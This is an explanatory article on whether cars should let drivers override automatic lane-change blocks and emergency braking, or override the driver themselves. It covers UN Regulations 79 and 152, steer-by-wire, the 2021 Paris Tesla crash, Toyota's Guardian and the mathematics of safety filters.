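# Human override in cars that block unsafe lane changes and collisions, and the future of manual driving

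## What it means for a driver to overrule a car, or a car to overrule a driver

Some driver assistance systems act when the driver makes a mistake. Older systems improve how a car carries out the driver's commands. Antilock brakes keep the wheels turning while the driver brakes hard, and electronic stability control brakes single wheels to stop a skid. Newer systems can act without a command or against one. Automatic emergency braking slows a car whose driver has not braked in time, and some cars now steer against a lane change when sensors detect another vehicle alongside. *Warning and control*, a page in Kia's owner's manual, describes two levels for the carmaker's lane-change function, a collision warning and then emergency steering.

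A guardian system leaves the driving to a person and intervenes only to prevent a crash. An intervention is any change the car makes to the driver's commands. Because the system's commands can conflict with the driver's, an engineer or a regulator has to decide beforehand which the car will follow.

### Two directions of override

In everyday speech, "override" can mean that a driver takes the wheel because they dislike how the car is steering itself, or that the car counters a driver's turn towards an occupied lane. It helps to use separate terms for these. A driver override is an action by which the driver cancels or overpowers what the car is doing, and an intervention is a change the car makes to the driver's command.

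Research on drivers overruling cars does not carry over neatly to cars overruling drivers. In *Take the Wheel*, Mok, Johns and colleagues (2016) put 40 adults in a driving simulator. For half of them, the automated steering weaved within the lane at four points on the route. Some drivers could override the automation only by switching it off with a button. Others could also grip the wheel, correct the car and let go, with the automation still on. Nine of the ten drivers who had both options corrected the weaving, against five of the ten who had only the button. The groups were small and the weaving was not dangerous, but the result suggests that people override more readily when doing so takes less effort. It is weak evidence about lane-change blocks, because there the driver is usually the one in error.

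A driver and a car can overrule each other within a second. The driver turns the wheel, the car intervenes, and the driver pushes back. The main difficulty in designing a block is deciding how the car should respond to that last push. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) distinguishes soft interventions, such as extra resistance in the steering wheel, which the driver can overpower, from hard interventions, which the driver cannot overpower while they last.

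If the driver can always cancel a block, the block is only strong advice, and a driver who has misjudged the gap can push through it as easily as one who has judged it correctly. A block the driver can never cancel takes away the driver's final control and conflicts with Japanese design guidelines, cited by Inagaki, that require drivers to be able to override such systems.

A few years later, in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, an essay on whether machines can prevent accidents from human error, the same researcher wrote that a system that locks the steering or cancels the driver's turn is effective provided that the machine's judgement is never wrong (Inagaki, 2018). In the essay's example, a tanker full of petrol just ahead suddenly brakes. Braking hard may not prevent a collision, and the lane that the system has closed may be the only way out, even with a car approaching in it. Stopping that swerve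 would be a false block, an intervention against a manoeuvre that was safe or necessary. The opposite failure is a missed hazard, a dangerous manoeuvre that the system lets through.

### The steps of intervention

Designers have four steps available before a crash, and each takes more away from the driver than the one before.

The car first warns the driver, usually with a light in the mirror or a sound. Only the driver moves the car at this stage, so the driver keeps final control. Inagaki notes that a warning may fail because too little time remains, the driver is distracted, or the driver dismisses it after a reasonable but wrong interpretation.

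The next step is resistance in the steering wheel. *Sharing of control for avoiding collisions* (Muslim and Itoh, 2016) describes a system that adds friction to the steering so that a hazardous lane change takes more effort. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020), a survey of systems in which driver and software steer together, notes that too little torque has no effect on the driver, while too much can overwhelm the driver and compromise safety.

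The next step after resistance is corrective steering or braking, in which the car changes its own path. In most cars a metal shaft links the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the motor that corrects the path turns this same shaft. A driver who applies enough force can therefore still override the motor, as Marcano and colleagues point out, which makes the correction a soft intervention. The car can also turn by braking the wheels on one side, and the driver cannot cancel that by holding the steering wheel still.

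The last step is to disconnect the steering wheel from the road wheels, so that turning it no longer turns the car. Muslim and Itoh describe this as cancelling the driver's steering input. The simplest way to do it is steer-by-wire, which links the steering wheel to the road wheels by signals instead of a mechanical column. Auto.cz's *Mercedes-Benz začal nabízet sériové řízení po drátě* describes the driver as only requesting a certain angle, while an electric motor does the turning. If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheels by using much more force. With steer-by-wire, the driver has no mechanical link to fall back on, and so cannot overpower the software.

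Marcano and colleagues express the sharing of control in a formula:

u = λ·uₐ + (1 − λ)·u_d

Shared steering can be written as u = λuₐ + (1 − λ)u_d, where u_d is the steering angle the driver chooses, uₐ is the angle the software computes, u is the angle the road wheels take, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the software's share. If the driver steers 2 degrees to the right and the software steers 1 degree to the left, the wheels turn half a degree to the right when λ is 0.5. When λ is two thirds, they point straight ahead. When λ is 1, they turn 1 degree to the left and the driver's input has no effect. In a car with a steering column, the formula is only a way of thinking about the torques that the driver and the software apply to one shaft. With steer-by-wire, software can compute it directly, and whoever writes the rule for λ decides who has final control.

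Steer-by-wire also separates what the driver feels from what the car does. One controller positions the road wheels, and another runs a motor that creates the resistance the driver feels in the steering wheel. A car could hold its lane while the steering wheel turned freely, or make the steering wheel harder to turn while still following the driver's steering.

Consumer Reports counts only a handful of vehicles with steer-by-wire, including the Tesla Cybertruck. Mercedes-Benz opened orders for it in the electric EQS on 6 October 2026, with conventional steering still available. Mercedes-Benz's *Pioneering spirit reloaded* (2026) presents it as a way to improve steering feel and make parking easier, and adds that if both signal paths failed, rear-axle steering and braking of single wheels could still guide the car sideways. Steer-by-wire does not itself block lane changes, but ordinary buyers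 can now get the hardware for a hard block.

### Where the automation levels fit

The six-level scale that discussions of car automation usually start from is a poor guide to whether the driver or the car prevails when they disagree. SAE International, a society of engineers, defines the scale in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions but may ask a person to take over. Level 4 cars don't need anyone to take over within their set conditions, and Level 5 cars have no limiting conditions. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, as Božović explains in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (2026).

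SAE International's scale measures who does the driving over a sustained stretch. It excludes emergency braking, stability control and lane keeping assistance because they intervene only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. By that reasoning, a car that blocks a lane change outright can still be a Level 0 car, and the person in it is still driving manually. Manual driving here means that a person steers and controls speed, with or without a guardian system.

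### A second and a half

A hypothetical example shows how little time there is for the four steps. A car travelling at 80 km/h, about 22 metres per second, drifts sideways at 1 metre per second toward a vehicle 1.5 metres away in its blind spot, the area beside and behind the car that the mirrors do not show. The time to collision, meaning the time until the two vehicles touch if neither changes speed or course, is 1.5 seconds, during which the car travels 33 metres.

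Suppose a warning sounds the instant the drift begins and the driver needs 1 second to react. That figure is plausible and slightly cautious, since Mok and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers reacted to alerts of imminent danger in under a second, though they needed up to three seconds to regain control. Those drivers were supervising automated driving, so the comparison is loose. After 1 second the gap has shrunk to half a metre, and half a second remains.

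Whether that is enough depends on how hard the car must steer back. A car moving sideways at speed v needs a steady sideways deceleration of v²/(2d) to stop within a gap d.

| Steering back takes effect after | Gap left | Sideways deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1.3 m | 0.4 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 1.3 s | 0.2 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1.4 s | 0.1 m | 5.0 m/s² |

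A deceleration of 1 m/s² is mild, and tyres on a dry road can supply several times as much. So the warning can work if it comes at once and the driver responds correctly. If it comes 0.3 seconds late, the driver has 20 centimetres left and must swerve sharply. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react hits the other vehicle before starting to steer.

Friction in the steering wheel can help as the driver begins to turn, but once the car is drifting, it serves mainly as a warning through the hands. A car travelling at 22 metres per second and moving sideways at 1 metre per second is pointing about 2.6 degrees across its lane. Friction holds the wheel where it is, so if the wheel is straight, the car continues at that angle until contact. To do more than warn the driver, the motor has to pull the wheel back.

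That pull is corrective steering, and it has plenty of time to work. If it takes effect after 0.2 seconds at 1 m/s², the drift ends a second later with 80 centimetres to spare, unless the driver holds the wheel against the motor. Braking all four wheels would be a poor choice, because the other vehicle is partly behind and would draw level. Braking only the wheels on the side away from that vehicle would turn the car back into its lane.

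A steer-by-wire car can ignore the driver's steering, so its software can wait before intervening. At 3 m/s², the car needs only 17 centimetres to stop the drift, so the correction can take effect as late as 1.3 seconds in. The driver would get the full second to respond to the warning, and the car would intervene only if no response came. Waiting should reduce false blocks, since many drivers will have corrected themselves by then, but a driver who disagrees with the intervention has about 0.2 seconds to object.

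### When an override counts

A car that blocks unsafe lane changes but sometimes lets the driver override it needs a rule for when a push on the wheel counts as an override. This is hard because drivers can make the same movement for different reasons. One driver pushes against the stiffened wheel because they haven't seen the vehicle in the blind spot, while another has seen a tanker brake ahead and means to swerve. A good rule would stop the first driver and let the second swerve.

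The simplest test of whether a driver can overrule the car is how hard they turn the wheel, and it needs no controls beyond the steering wheel. But that force depends on the driver's strength and how startled they are, neither of which has much to do with whether the driver is right.

Another option is to delay the override until the driver has held on for a set time. Mok and colleagues' simulator ignored any grip on the wheel shorter than 0.5 seconds, to filter out accidental touches. In the invented case, a driver who reacts after 1 second and must then hold on for half a second overrides the car only at the moment of contact. The driver behind the tanker travels 11 metres in the same half second. A delay also doesn't stop an unaware driver who keeps pushing.

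Requiring a second action to confirm, such as pressing a button while turning, comes closer to testing intention because few people would do it by mistake, but drivers might also fail to do it in an emergency. Of the five drivers in the simulator who intervened when only the button was available, four tried the wheel first, although nobody had told them the wheel did anything.

A car could also accept overrides only in some circumstances, such as at low speed or away from motorways. Drivers could learn such a rule in advance, but the car would refuse overrides on the roads where the tanker is most dangerous. A car might instead give way whenever a sensor reports a fault, which would cover a broken radar but not a working sensor that mistakes a shadow or a barrier for a car.

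Some researchers would have software continuously adjust how much control it shares with the driver. Marcano and colleagues list systems that set the software's share by the driver's state, the time to collision or the time until the car crosses the lane marking. In the computer simulations of *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the automation yields when the driver's command is sufficient and avoids the obstacle itself when it is not. But the automation also determines whether the command is sufficient. If its sensors detect a car alongside but miss the brake lights of a tanker ahead, it will classify the driver's swerve away from the tanker as a mistake, and the driver's override will fail.

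People take four positions on conflicts between driver and car. The first is that the driver should overrule the car, because the driver is responsible for the outcome and may see what the sensors miss. The second is that the car should overrule the driver when a crash is otherwise unavoidable, as determined by a safety filter, which is software that checks each command and replaces dangerous ones. The third is that driverless cars should replace manual driving on public roads, which would end the conflict. The fourth is that the law should protect manual driving for its own sake, even if driverless cars turn out to be safer.

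## The case for letting the driver overrule the car

A driver can correct a car's mistake only if the driver can override it. Much of vehicle law already rests on this argument. An older text of the UN steering rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, says the driver can override any steering assistance by deliberate action, "for example, to avoid an unforeseen object in the road". The tanker in Inagaki's essay is one such object.

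### What the driver may know

Automatic emergency braking has been on the road longer than lane-change blocks, and the reasons for letting drivers overrule it also apply to those blocks. Seiniger (2021) notes in a set of slides that emergency braking systems typically brake one to two seconds before a predicted crash, and that the driver can always overrule them because the prediction may be wrong. The systems detect the vehicle ahead quite well but usually not the whole scene, and they cannot reliably infer what the driver intends, such as whether a driver closing on a slow van is about to pull into an empty lane.

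According to Seiniger, automatic braking is safe to start once the driver can no longer steer round the obstacle. Whether a car can wait that long and still avoid a crash depends on its speed. A driver who must move 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s² to pass a stationary obstacle needs 0.9 seconds at any speed. A car travelling at speed v and braking at deceleration a must start at least v/(2a) before impact to stop in time. At 9 m/s², that is 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.2 seconds at 80 km/h. In town, the car can therefore wait until a swerve is impossible and still stop in time. On a faster road, it must either brake while the driver can still swerve or hit the obstacle at reduced speed. Hard braking also uses tyre grip that the swerve needs, so a driver who has chosen to swerve needs a way to cancel the braking.

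Regulators accept that these systems are built to handle only a narrow range of conditions and hazards. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft national standard, reprints UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars. The regulation's pedestrian requirements apply on a flat, dry road in good light, with one pedestrian walking straight across and nothing else close by. In those conditions an unladen passenger car must avoid the pedestrian at speeds up to 42 km/h, but at 60 km/h it may still hit them at 35 km/h. In heavy rain or on a bend, where a driver could well know better than the car, the system must not simply switch itself off, but the regulation sets no impact speed for it to meet.

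A car that brakes when there is no hazard also endangers the people behind it. In a letter to French accident investigators, Tesla (2025) argued that drivers who could not cancel false braking could do nothing about a vehicle close behind, and that a rear-end collision above 70 km/h can injure or kill. Tesla has an interest in defending its own design, but Seiniger also lists the danger to following traffic among the limits of these systems.

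The other argument concerns responsibility, since courts and insurers normally hold the driver responsible for what a manually driven car does. If that rule still applies when the car refuses a command, drivers can be held liable for movements they could not prevent. Legislators could solve this by making the manufacturer liable whenever the car refuses, so the argument is weaker against a hard block that comes with such a change in the law.

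### When the driver is the one in error

The obvious objection is that lane-change blocks exist because drivers make mistakes, and a driver who has not seen the other vehicle will override the block believing the lane is clear. The most serious example of a mistaken override comes from emergency braking. On the evening of 11 December 2021, a Tesla under manual control on the Avenue d'Ivry in Paris suddenly braked, according to the *Technical inquiry report on the electric vehicle accident* by the BEA-TT, France's land transport accident investigator. The car probably braked in error, since the driver saw no obstacle. The driver probably mistook the braking for the normal slowing of an electric car when the accelerator is released, and pressed the accelerator hard. This cancelled the braking, and the car shot forward.

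The driver panicked and kept the pedal down without realising it. The car struck and killed a cyclist at 118 km/h, and at 140 km/h it hit street furniture, including a glass container that exploded, injuring about twenty people. The BEA-TT gave the driver's pedal mistake as the main cause and the ability to cancel the braking with the accelerator as a contributing factor. It recommended that Tesla remove this override and that the French government seek a change to Regulation 152 so that drivers could no longer interrupt emergency braking.

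The government declined, and its energy and climate directorate, the DGEC (2025), replied that a safety system must not be able to stop a driver from consciously controlling the vehicle. But it accepted that Regulation 152 defines "conscious" too loosely. The regulation lets a driver interrupt the braking by any positive action that indicates awareness of the emergency, and gives flooring the accelerator as an example. In Paris, a driver floored the accelerator without knowing that the car was braking by itself. The DGEC therefore proposed that an action should count as an override only if the driver is aware of the automatic braking as well as of any emergency.

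That principle is sound, but a pedal sensor cannot detect whether a driver is aware of anything. It may be better to separate the two things the accelerator did in Paris. When the driver presses the pedal, the car could release its brakes but withhold full power for a moment. The driver would keep the override, and a mistaken press would do much less damage.

The dispute has since reached the UN working party on automated vehicles. *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), from the UN vehicle rulemaking archive GlobalAutoRegs, records that France told the working party in September 2025 that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports of false braking. The carmakers' association OICA answered that pressing the accelerator was one way to suppress unwanted braking. It also doubted that Regulation 152, the UN rule on automatic emergency braking, was the main cause of a crash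 at 140 km/h in a city. GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS* (2026) shows that by January 2026 the working party had approved a proposal from Germany and Japan for a group to revise the regulation.

The case for override depends on how often the car is wrong and how often drivers cancel correct blocks. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 intervention in 100 is a false block, that drivers override 9 in 10 false blocks, and that a false block left standing does as much harm as a correct block that a driver cancels. In 10,000 interventions, drivers would override 90 of the 100 false blocks. If they also overrode more than 90 of the 9,900 correct blocks, or about 0.9%, the override would do more harm than good. Many false blocks are only a nuisance, so the real threshold is probably lower. Simulator trials can measure how often drivers override correct blocks.

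Supporters of override reply that many drivers who start an unsafe lane change simply have not noticed the other vehicle, and that a pull on the wheel alerts them. They also argue that override makes imperfect systems tolerable. According to the introduction to Regulation 152, false warnings and false braking should not be so common that drivers switch the system off. A driver who can cancel a mistaken intervention has less reason to switch off the system and lose the useful ones.

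### How override works in cars on sale

In a car that steers itself along its lane, the driver overrides by turning the wheel. The steering column usually contains a torsion bar, a short rod that twists slightly under load, and a sensor that reads the twist as torque. *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, a paper by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura from the steering supplier JTEKT, describes an arrangement shared by virtually all steering systems on the market. One software loop amplifies the driver's effort while another holds the planned angle, and weights set the influence of each. When the driver's torque rises far enough, the software switches the weights in the driver's favour. According to the paper, this abrupt change misleads drivers by suggesting that the person and the car never steer together.

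*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), from UNECE, the UN body that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, limits the effort a driver needs to override emergency steering. Under amendments in force since 16 October 2018, if a driver starts to change lanes towards a vehicle in the next lane, for example, the car may steer back into its original lane, but must warn the driver no later than the moment it starts to steer. The driver must be able to override it with a force of no more than 50 newtons at the wheel, roughly the effort of lifting a 5-kilogram weight. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a torque of about 9.5 newton-metres.

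Wherever Regulation 79 applies, the 50-newton limit makes this lane-change block a soft intervention by law. In a steer-by-wire car, the software must therefore detect the driver's push on the wheel and give way. The manufacturer must document for the approval authority how it keeps the override force below the limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) reports that the UN forum voted 35 to 0 in June 2025 to clarify the provisions for steer-by-wire.

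GlobalAutoRegs' *OICA-CLEPA bench study* reports that carmakers and parts suppliers tested the 50-newton figure and all the participants agreed that a driver could easily handle that force. But a force low enough for a frail driver to overcome will not stop a driver who has not seen the car alongside.

Under Regulation 152, a driver can interrupt automatic emergency braking by steering, flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. Each manufacturer must give the approval authority a list of the actions that interrupt braking in its cars, so the list can differ between makes.

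Switching a system off differs from overriding it, because it removes the protection before any emergency arises. If a car has a manual switch for emergency braking, Regulation 152 requires at least two deliberate actions to turn the system off, allows this only at 10 km/h or less, and requires the system to come back on the next time the driver starts the car. An automatic stop-start restart at traffic lights does not count. The car may also suspend the system by itself in a car wash, under tow or off the road, but must restore it as soon as those conditions end. Turning off stability control can also turn off emergency braking, and an April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) would extend the two-action rule for such cases to earlier versions of the regulation.

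### What the rules require

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined and the United States has not, stands above these technical rules. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Read literally, that would rule out any hard intervention. An added paragraph relaxed the requirement in March 2016, so a system that influences how the car drives now complies if it meets the UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention therefore does not guarantee that the driver can overrule the car. A lane-change block that nobody could overpower would comply with Article 8 if the UN forum approved it.

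Article 34bis covers cars that drive themselves. It works by "deeming" the requirement for a driver to be satisfied when an automated driving system is in use, as the UK government (2021) explained in a memorandum on the amendment. It has been in force since 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch treaty database in Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention* (2021). The article does not cover guardian systems, because a person is still driving.

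| Rule | Date | Must the driver be able to override? | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79, emergency steering | In force 16 October 2018 | Yes, with 50 newtons or less | Allowed |
| UN Regulation 152, emergency braking | In force 22 January 2020 | Yes, by an action that indicates awareness | Two actions, at 10 km/h or less; on again at the next start |
| EU emergency lane keeping | New models July 2022, all new cars July 2024 | Yes | A sequence of actions; on again at the next start |
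| EU intelligent speed assistance | New models July 2022, all new cars July 2024 | Yes | Allowed; on again at the next start |
| US emergency braking, FMVSS 127 | Issued 2024, for cars from September 2029 | No such duty | No switch solely for this purpose |

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* gives the date used here for Regulation 152, which is that of its first version. Later amendments have changed its terms. The two EU systems, emergency lane keeping and intelligent speed assistance, come from the General Safety Regulation of 2019. Emergency lane keeping steers a car back when it is about to drift out of its lane. Intelligent speed assistance reads the speed limit and warns the driver or reduces power, but the driver can exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator.

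The final rule on automatic emergency braking from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, as issued in 2024, bars any control whose only purpose is to turn the system off. A control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, may still turn it off. Unlike the UN regulation, the US rule does not require that a driver be able to interrupt the braking, so manufacturers decide whether drivers can. An American driver could therefore have a system that is harder to switch off than a European one, but no legal right to cancel a single false intervention.

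Some newer rules limit the driver on purpose. UN Regulation 175 deals with drivers who press the accelerator when they mean to brake. The system uses sensors to detect objects in front of and behind the car, and prevents a sudden surge towards them. The regulation took effect on 23 June 2025, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175*, and since 11 January 2026 it has also covered light goods vehicles and more situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026). UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal. While countries were still discussing the idea, a German expert argued that such systems needed regulation because they could override the driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

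A hard press on the accelerator cancels emergency braking under Regulation 152, but under Regulation 175 the car can suppress that same press. The two rules can coexist because Regulation 175, which covers pedal errors, applies when an object is close by. For the same reason, it would probably not have helped in Paris, where the car had nothing in front of it when the driver pressed the pedal.

American states have begun to limit the speed of particular drivers. Under a Virginia law that took effect in July 2026, judges can order a speed limiter for people convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 miles per hour. Washington State has passed a law for drivers who lose their licence over speeding, and it takes effect in 2029. These laws take the override only from people with a record of dangerous speeding. This addresses the problem of mistaken drivers more precisely than a rule for everyone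 would, but it does nothing about a careful driver who misses a car in the blind spot.

In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and can prevent or limit driving. The agency missed its November 2024 deadline. Opponents in Congress call the technology a "kill switch" and have tried to block its funding, while campaigners against drunk driving want the rule finished. Few people would defend a drunk driver's right to overrule the car, so the dispute is about sober drivers whom the sensors misjudge. The objection is the same as for false blocks, except that the error could affect a whole trip instead of one maneuver.

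### When the car starts the lane change

The responsibility argument is tested most when the car itself decides to change lanes. Regulation 79 originally allowed only lane changes that the driver requested. The driver switches on the indicator, and the car begins to move sideways at least one second later. It starts to cross the lane marking three to five seconds after the request and must then complete the manoeuvre in under five seconds. The driver can override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force or cancel the lane change with the indicator.

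The car can also decline the request. It must abandon the lane change before crossing the marking if a vehicle coming up behind in the next lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to keep a one-second gap. The regulation turns this into a minimum distance:

S = (v_r − v)·t_B + (v_r − v)²/(2a) + v·t_G

Here v_r is the speed of the approaching vehicle, v is the speed of the car changing lanes, t_B is the 0.4 seconds before the other driver brakes, a is 3 m/s² and t_G is the one-second gap. For a car at 100 km/h and a vehicle approaching at 130 km/h, the distance is about 43 metres. If the approaching vehicle is closer than that, the car will not make the change, but the driver can still steer into the other lane by hand.

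In a system-initiated lane change, the car changes lanes without the driver requesting or confirming it, for instance to overtake a slower vehicle. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) sets out the objection of the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels. These systems count as Level 2, so the driver remains responsible for a manoeuvre that the car chose. Drivers must supervise for long periods, which people do badly, and they have less reason to watch the system the better it works. Mütze cites research in which drivers who were used to such systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the assistance on as when driving manually.

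This is also a problem for the case for override, which assumes an attentive driver. According to Mütze, the UN's rules for monitoring drivers of these systems allow up to five seconds of distraction. A car that had to finish its lane change within five seconds could begin and end one while the driver looked elsewhere, leaving the driver no practical chance to use the legal power to overrule it.

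Mütze accepts brief emergency interventions, but asked governments to forbid comfort manoeuvres in Level 2 cars until scientists agree that they are safe. Mütze considers Level 3 systems the fairer way to offer the same convenience, because responsibility passes to the system while it drives. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the first UN regulation specifically for these driver control assistance systems, took effect on 22 September 2024, about two weeks after the briefing appeared. Despite the council's opposition to this approach, UN amendments in 2025 made it possible for systems to start manoeuvres on motorways while the driver remains responsible for them.

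### Designs that yield to the driver's intention

A car that could detect what its driver intends would not need a fixed force threshold. Several research groups have built steering systems designed to do this, mostly for cars that are already keeping their lane.

*Smooth Transitions in Shared Control Using Constraint-Admissible Sets* (Kalabić and Di Cairano, 2019) describes a system from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory that the driver controls entirely through the steering wheel. The software has limits for smooth driving, which in the tests were 1 metre from the centre of the lane, a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, and caps on how far and how fast the steering turned. It calculates in advance every state from which its own steering could keep the car within those limits indefinitely. When the driver turns the wheel, the software calculates a penalty for returning to the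 centre of the lane and another for following a smooth path into the next lane. If the lane change has the lower penalty and the car can follow that path within the limits, the car completes the change. If the driver has pushed the car outside the limits, the software hands the steering to the driver.

The researchers tested this at a simulated 80 km/h with a gaming wheel, and reported smooth transitions and a quick handover. They wanted the driver to have nearly full authority at all times because conditions change faster on the road than in the air, where pilots have time for an orderly handover. But the software models only the car's position in the lane, its angle and its steering, not other vehicles, so it would help a driver into an occupied lane as smoothly as into an empty one.

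*Predictive shared steering control for driver override in automated driving* describes a related design, in which software detects that the driver means to change lanes and then helps with the steering. Drivers in a simulator regained control easily and smoothly. In a design by Fuchs and colleagues, the driver instead signals the intention by force, turning on the indicator and steering against resistance until the car is 0.2 metres off its planned path. The software then moves that path to the next lane and guides the car there. Six people tried it at 50 km/h on a straight road.

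Fuchs and colleagues argue that this makes blind-spot intervention unnecessary, because a driver who has to work to start a lane change will check the traffic first. Their test does not support so strong a conclusion, because it measured how much effort drivers put into turning the wheel, which is a poor measure of whether they looked over their shoulder. A driver who is sure the lane is empty will push through the resistance as firmly as one who has checked.

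Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, leave the steering alone and help with speed, so that the gap in the next lane stays large enough. The software adds its own acceleration to the driver's:

u = u_H + u_AV

Here u_H is what the driver commands and u_AV is what the software adds. The driver's command always counts in full, unlike in the formula from Marcano and colleagues. The software could still cancel that command by adding an equal and opposite acceleration, so one version of the controller penalizes any acceleration the software adds. In simulations based on recorded traffic, this version changed lanes earlier than a Level 2 system did, but the traffic behind absorbed changes of speed slightly less well.

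All of these designs settle a disagreement between a driver who wants to change lanes and a car that is following its lane. A block faces a different problem, because a driver who has overlooked the vehicle alongside does intend to change lanes, and a car that detected this intention perfectly would allow the change. The car would need to detect whether the driver has seen the other vehicle. Eye-tracking cameras are the obvious candidate, but Fuchs and colleagues doubt that gaze direction is a reliable sign of attention, and Mütze likewise objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

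## The case for letting the car overrule the driver

Supporters of guardian systems base their case on the car's ability to calculate where the driver's command will lead, even though it cannot easily detect whether the driver has seen the vehicle alongside.

### Toyota's Guardian

The best-known version of this idea is Toyota's Guardian, which Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, presented at the CES technology show in Las Vegas. The institute's transcript, *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), begins with a three-car crash on a Californian motorway in which nobody was hurt. One of the institute's test cars recorded the crash while a person was driving with the automation off and the sensors running. Engineers turned the recording into a simulation, then recreated the scene on a test track with real cars and a soft dummy vehicle. The best way for Guardian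 to avoid the crash was to accelerate away from the vehicles closing in.

In another demonstration, a vehicle pulled out from behind parked cars too late for any approaching car to stop in time. Guardian warned the driver, steered into the next lane, which was briefly clear, and steered back before reaching an obstruction there. Unlike a lane-change block, this system could move a car out of its lane as well as keep it there.

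Pratt called the method "blended envelope control" and took it from fighter jets. When the pilot of a modern jet moves the stick, a computer translates the movement into commands that keep the aircraft stable and within its safe limits, known as its envelope. A driver with Guardian would likewise feel fully in control most of the time, but near the edge of the envelope the car would begin to nudge the driver back. Pratt stressed that control would blend gradually rather than switch between person and machine.

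The word "blended" describes how the handover feels, but not whether the driver or the car has final control at the limit. In Pratt's example, a driver with Guardian on a slalom course never clips a cone, whatever the driver does with the controls. If that is true, the driver's share of the steering must fall to zero at the last moment, so Guardian steps in gradually but ends by overriding the driver completely.

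Toyota acknowledged in its press release that envelope control is much harder in a car than in a jet, because the car's limits depend on what it perceives around it and how it expects those things to move, as well as on its physics. A jet's computer can work out its limits largely from measurements of the jet. Unlike cones, cyclists move, so Guardian would have to predict what they are about to do.

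### Pratt's argument against driverless cars as the only route to safety

Software that can detect hazards, predict traffic and plan a safe path well enough to drive alone can also run in a car that a person drives, and act only when the person is about to crash. Saving lives is therefore no reason to remove the driver. In IEEE Spectrum's *Gill Pratt of Toyota*, an interview from before the 2020 Olympics, Pratt called it backwards thinking to justify driverless cars by the lives they would save, as many developers do, even if the cars were ten times safer than a person. Toyota Research Institute built its research cars with one set of sensors and cameras for both Guardian, which steps in when a human driver is about to crash, and Chauffeur, the driverless mode. Pratt accepted that taxi and truck companies could have a reason to remove the driver, which is to save the driver's wages.

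Pratt also told the magazine that Chauffeur needed vastly more validation than anyone had yet done, while features of Guardian could reach production cars soon. A driverless car has to cope with everything, including a police officer who waves traffic through a red light. A guardian system can leave that situation to the driver, and if it misses a hazard, the driver may still see it. In the CES talk Pratt concluded that if the technology can save lives in human-driven cars now, carmakers have a moral obligation to use it there without waiting for driverless cars.

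Like Mütze, Pratt also argued that people trust an automated system too much once it works well. Guardian reverses the roles, so the person drives and the machine monitors.

Less carries over from a driverless car to a guardian system than Pratt suggests, because a driverless car also chooses its own speed and distance. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.3 seconds to begin braking at 8 m/s². From 50 km/h the car stops after about 16 metres. From 70 km/h it hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. A driverless car might have been doing 50 on that street, but a guardian system that waits for an emergency has to brake from the driver's 70. It could instead hold the driver to 50 in case somebody steps out, but then it would be intervening on most streets most of the time. Measuring how much safety is lost would take crash statistics.

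Because a guardian system shares software with driverless cars, it also shares their mistakes. Pratt's example of a hard problem for driverless cars was predicting when a pedestrian will try to cross, and a guardian system needs the same prediction to set the limits of its envelope. His case is therefore strongest for dangers that the sensors identify almost without error, and it weakens as the system handles more of the situations that make driverless cars difficult to build.

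### The safe set

"Edge of the envelope" has a precise meaning in the mathematics of safety filters. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) sets it out for a racing simulator. The work came from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, which had continued this line of research.

The variable x is the state of the car and its surroundings (positions, speeds, wheel angles), and u is a command, a combination of steering, accelerator and brake. The function g(x) measures how far the car is from failure. In the racing study, g(x) is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller, and it turns negative once the car leaves the track or touches the opponent.

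Distance alone is a poor guide to danger. A car half a metre from its neighbour is safe if both are travelling straight, and doomed if it is sliding sideways fast enough. What matters is the smallest distance that the car will reach if it does the best it can from now on. That quantity is the value V(x):

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Here f(x, u) is the state one time step later if the car carries out command u. The formula works backwards from the future, setting the value of each state to the smaller of the distance the car has now and the best value it can reach in the next step.

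The safe set is every state where V is zero or more, meaning some sequence of commands can still avoid a crash. When V is negative, a crash is unavoidable, even if the car has not touched anything yet.

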